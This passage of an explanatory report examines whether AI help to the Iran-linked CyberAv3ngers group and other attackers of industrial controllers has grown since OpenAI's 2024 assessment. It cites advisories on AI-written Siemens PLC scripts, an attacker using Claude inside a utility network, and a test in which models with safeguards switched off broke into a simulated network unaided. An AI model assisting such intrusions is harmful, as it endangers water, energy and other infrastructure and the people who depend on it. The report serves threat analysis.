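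Three later OpenAI threat reports don't update the company's view of how much its models help hackers who attack industrial equipment. The case studies in February's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to approach American officials and analysts. June's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and October's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* cover influence operations, one of them Iranian.

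OpenAI's statements about AI and hacking in general show the clearest change. In a 2026 action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that malicious actors were using AI to automate reconnaissance, speed up malware development and increase the scale of their operations, and that they "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". All three uses concern speed or reach, which OpenAI's 2024 conclusion about CyberAv3ngers did not mention.

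OpenAI's models had also improved. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, which a model can reach by meaningfully assisting "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations".

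OpenAI's low estimate of what the accounts gained in 2024 is probably right for the password and product questions, and less certain for the scripts. But the assessment of GPT-4o that OpenAI cited can't be used to judge how much a model released in 2026 could help a group asking for the same scripts.

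## Do later attacks on industrial controllers change that assessment?

Nobody has publicly connected a later attack to the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned, so later attacks can't show how much the group gained in 2024. They do suggest that "limited, incremental" probably wouldn't describe AI's help in 2026, at least for writing scripts and learning about unfamiliar equipment. But the clearest evidence of AI use comes from attackers whom US agencies haven't named, and the sources that tie CyberAv3ngers most firmly to particular attacks don't report any use of AI.

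| Event | Did AI play a part? | Was it CyberAv3ngers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOCONTROL malware, described in December 2024 | Not reported | Researchers link it to the group |
| Attacks on American controllers from March 2026 | Not reported | US agencies say "similar"; one security company says yes |
| Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 | Not reported | Suspected, but not established |
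| Scripts for Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Yes, according to US agencies | The agencies named nobody |
| Attacks on French supermarket refrigeration, October 2026 | Not determined | France blames Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC unit that US agencies link to the group |
| Attacks in the FBI's December 2026 warning | Yes, according to the FBI | The FBI named nobody |

### IOCONTROL

In December 2024, two months after OpenAI's report, the industrial security company Claroty described IOCONTROL, malware that researchers link to CyberAv3ngers. It runs on small, connected Linux devices. According to VPNCentral's *Iran-linked CyberAv3ngers targets water utilities and industrial controllers across the US*, its developers built it for routers, PLCs, HMIs, cameras, firewalls and fuel-management systems from several manufacturers, including Unitronics. Its messages look like these devices' normal traffic,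 so it is hard to spot on a poorly monitored network.

In 2023 the attackers needed only a published password. IOCONTROL took more skill because its developers had to make it work on many kinds of equipment. By April 2025, Wired was calling CyberAv3ngers the Iranian government's "most active hackers focused on industrial control systems", in an article that WaterISAC's *A Deep Dive into the Iranian-Backed CyberAv3ngers* (2025) summarizes.

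VPNCentral doesn't mention AI in its description of the IOCONTROL malware. Some of the requests OpenAI published, such as the questions about industrial routers and a failing bash script, could have come from people working on something similar. But these are common questions, and OpenAI didn't date them. If anything, IOCONTROL slightly supports OpenAI's low estimate, since a group that could write it had programmers who didn't need a chatbot for simple scripts. The people asking ChatGPT for help may have been less skilled colleagues, though.

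### The 2026 campaign

From at least March 2026, intruders disrupted PLCs at American water, energy and local government sites. On April 7, the FBI and five other US agencies blamed a group of "Iranian-affiliated" hackers in advisory AA26-097A. At first the advisory focused mainly on Rockwell Automation controllers but warned that the intruders might also be targeting other makes, including Siemens. The intruders had copied project files, which hold a controller's logic and settings, and falsified the readings on operators' screens.

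The July 22 update confirmed that controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens were also targets, and it described more serious tampering. The intruders had changed and deleted control logic and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses, which the agencies didn't quantify.

In one case, the FBI found that the intruders had loaded a project file that preserved the victim's working logic but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. At a pumping station, such a change might leave the pump working normally but remove the rule that stops it when the tank is full. Unlike the empty program of 2023, the 2026 file had to be written by someone who had found and understood the safety instructions in the victim's program.

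The method of access had changed much less. The controllers were again reachable from the internet and poorly configured. The intruders connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software, which they ran on rented servers.

The agencies' account of these methods doesn't mention AI. AI could have helped, because a current language model can explain an unfamiliar control program, and the stolen project files would have supplied details of the site that the model otherwise lacks. But a state can also hire an experienced control engineer to do the same work.

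### Who was behind it?

The agencies wrote that they had "previously reported on similar activity" by CyberAv3ngers, wording that does not identify the group as responsible. Unit 42 went further on November 30 and named CyberAv3ngers as the group behind a campaign against water, wastewater and energy organizations in the United States and Britain.

The agencies and Unit 42 are almost certainly describing the same campaign. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's research, lists five of the servers' internet addresses, all of which appear in the agencies' July update. The match doesn't show who rented the servers. The two accounts also may not be independent, because Unit 42 could have started from the addresses the agencies had published.

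According to IntelFusions, the operators spent 18 months renting and rotating servers equipped with ordinary commercial engineering software. Unit 42 found more than 65 of these servers. On one in Switzerland, the operators added tools for another kind of industrial system about once a month between March and June 2026. On one day in November 2025, nine servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organizations.

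None of this required AI, and IntelFusions doesn't mention its use. Conventional scanning software can send thousands of probes in a day, and installing a new engineering package each month is a modest pace for a state-backed team. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) also emphasized the expansion from one manufacturer's controllers to several, but practice and money alone could explain it.

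Part of the disagreement may be about who the name CyberAv3ngers covers. If it is only one of the personas that the Shahid Kaveh unit uses, an attack by the unit may not be the work of the people who asked ChatGPT about routers. Security companies tend to use one name for all of them, while the agencies described the 2026 intruders more cautiously.

The attribution is even weaker for a wave of attacks on water systems that summer. CISA counted more than 100 American water systems targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. Water Online (2026) reported that the attacks hit more than 30 facilities in Minnesota and temporarily shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham, a town of 1,700 people.

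On August 10, IOActive (2026), a security company, wrote that nobody had named those responsible for the Minnesota attacks, although CyberAv3ngers and another Iranian-affiliated group, Handala, fitted the profile. Ten days later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects. A matching profile is weak evidence because CyberAv3ngers is the best-known group attacking water utilities and would be an obvious suspect whoever was responsible.

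### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The strongest official evidence that AI is helping attackers with industrial controllers is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on August 19, 2026. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write and quickly improve scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers. The scripts looked like legitimate monitoring tools, but they could read and change a controller's memory, settings and control logic.

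The attackers found exposed controllers with internet scanning services and exploited known flaws and default or weak logins. They wrote their scripts with AI assistance, using public information and a free software library for communicating with Siemens equipment. They targeted five controller families, including models that handle safety functions. The most affected sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

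The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance, testing their scripts and preparing for later disruption. They called the threat "active" and "not a theoretical risk", but they didn't report that the scripts had stopped a plant or damaged equipment.

The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. This is a much higher estimate of AI's effect than OpenAI's in 2024, and the agencies don't sell AI models. But they published no measurements and didn't say which models the attackers used or how they knew that AI had written the scripts. The library also made the scripts easier to write, since it already handled communication with the controllers, much as a ready-made Modbus client would have in 2024.

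Several of the tasks resemble those in the requests OpenAI published:

| Task | Requests to ChatGPT, published in 2024 | Siemens activity, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding targets | Common PLCs in Jordan; industrial protocols and ports that can connect to the internet | Scanning services that show exposed Siemens controllers |
| Getting in | Default logins for a building-automation device and a router | Default or weak logins; known flaws |
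| Writing code | A Modbus client; help with a failing bash script | AI-written scripts that read and change controllers |
| Avoiding detection | Obfuscating code | Disguising scripts as monitoring tools |
| Collecting passwords from computers | Four requests | Not described |

This doesn't show that the same people were involved. Anyone who attacks exposed controllers has to find them, get in and exchange data with them, so most groups doing this would produce a similar list. None of the 17 requests mentioned Siemens.

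The August advisory and the July update to AA26-097A, which blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers, both mention the Siemens S7-1200 series, so an Iranian link is plausible. But the July update described intruders using Siemens' own programming software, while the August advisory described AI-written scripts. One group could have used both, or two groups could have been involved. All five agencies behind the August advisory had also signed the July update, but this time they named neither a group nor a country. They may have lacked the evidence, or had reasons not to publish it.

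Anomali (2026), a security company, listed CyberAv3ngers as the actor behind the Siemens activity, but the advisory doesn't support that. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, more accurately called the attackers "unidentified".

### Signs of AI on the group's own servers

The best evidence that CyberAv3ngers itself still uses AI comes from Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that calls the group GreenJuliett. In October 2026 its researchers found a configuration for LiteLLM, a free tool for using several AI models through one interface, on servers they thought the group's operators were likely using. They also found chat applications made for Persian speakers, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026).

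Sabin (2026) reported in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that the researchers also saw communication between servers probably belonging to the group and servers hosting Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They had not confirmed any particular misuse. Connections between servers can show that somebody may have used a model, but not what they asked or whether they got a useful answer. In the 2024 case, by contrast, OpenAI published the requests but not the evidence connecting them to the group.

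If the researchers are right about the servers, the group has made AI a more permanent part of its work than it would be with a few personal chatbot accounts. LiteLLM would also let the group switch to another company's model fairly easily after a ban.

Between August and October, servers linked to the group also probed or tried to break into firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, including Jordan, which was named in the 2024 requests. These firewalls often protect industrial networks from the internet. This is consistent with the group preparing in 2024 for targets it couldn't reach directly, although Jordan was only one of the six countries and Israel was another.

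Recorded Future hasn't established that AI played a part in any of the group's attacks. In the most damaging attack it considered, on October 11 and 12, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops, causing fires and losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh. Recorded Future thinks the group or an affiliate was probably responsible, but it has not independently tied the group's servers to the attack.

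### How much could AI help now?

Sean Tufts, an executive at Claroty, told Sabin that the company had recently used AI to recreate six months of manual research on refrigeration equipment from Danfoss, one of the brands attacked in France, in 28 minutes and for about $6. That saved far more time than the few minutes ChatGPT probably saved the group on each password in 2024. But Claroty had already done the research once, so its staff presumably knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong answer. Claroty also sells protection against such attacks, and learning how a device works is only part of attacking it.

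*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a real intrusion in which an attacker used Claude inside the network of a water and drainage utility. Claude found a server connecting the office network to industrial equipment and identified it as an important target, although nobody had given it any information about industrial systems. Dragos' description of this step doesn't mention CyberAv3ngers, but it shows a model contributing industrial knowledge that the attacker hadn't supplied, which is more than finding a default password.

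Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) thought AI had not yet closed the gap in expertise. It wrote on August 3 that the day was "not far off" when AI tools could supply the expertise that ordinary attackers lack compared with specialists in attacking physical equipment. This is compatible with the Siemens advisory, which was mainly about writing scripts. A script can change a value on a controller, but the attacker still has to know which change would cause harm.

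AI may also not be the main reason attacks increased. Tufts thought geopolitical tensions had contributed more, and the agencies wrote that the Iranian-affiliated campaigns had escalated "likely in response to hostilities" with the United States and Israel. A group could have become much more destructive in 2026 simply because its government wanted more damage.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, whose assessment OpenAI cited in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, the British government institute's hardest simulated network. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50,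 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public couldn't expect the same results. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model an early advantage.

Despite its name, Zero Energy probably didn't include industrial controllers. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the IT network of a fictional company doing commercial research. The test is most relevant to the 2024 requests about stealing passwords and moving between office computers. A model this capable could do much of that work itself instead of explaining it one step at a time. The test is less relevant to altering a pump's control logic, and attackers don't need the abilities it tested when a controller is directly on the internet.

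Attackers were using more automated tools by late 2026. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI had listed 102 internet addresses and ways to recognize ARTEX, automated hacking software that British officials had also highlighted.

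ARTEX is free to download. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running it on November 19, about twice as many as a month earlier, but hadn't confirmed that each was being used in attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the people or groups behind the campaigns. The FBI aimed its advice particularly at organizations running online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers use. The warning is therefore weak evidence about both CyberAv3ngers and industrial controllers.
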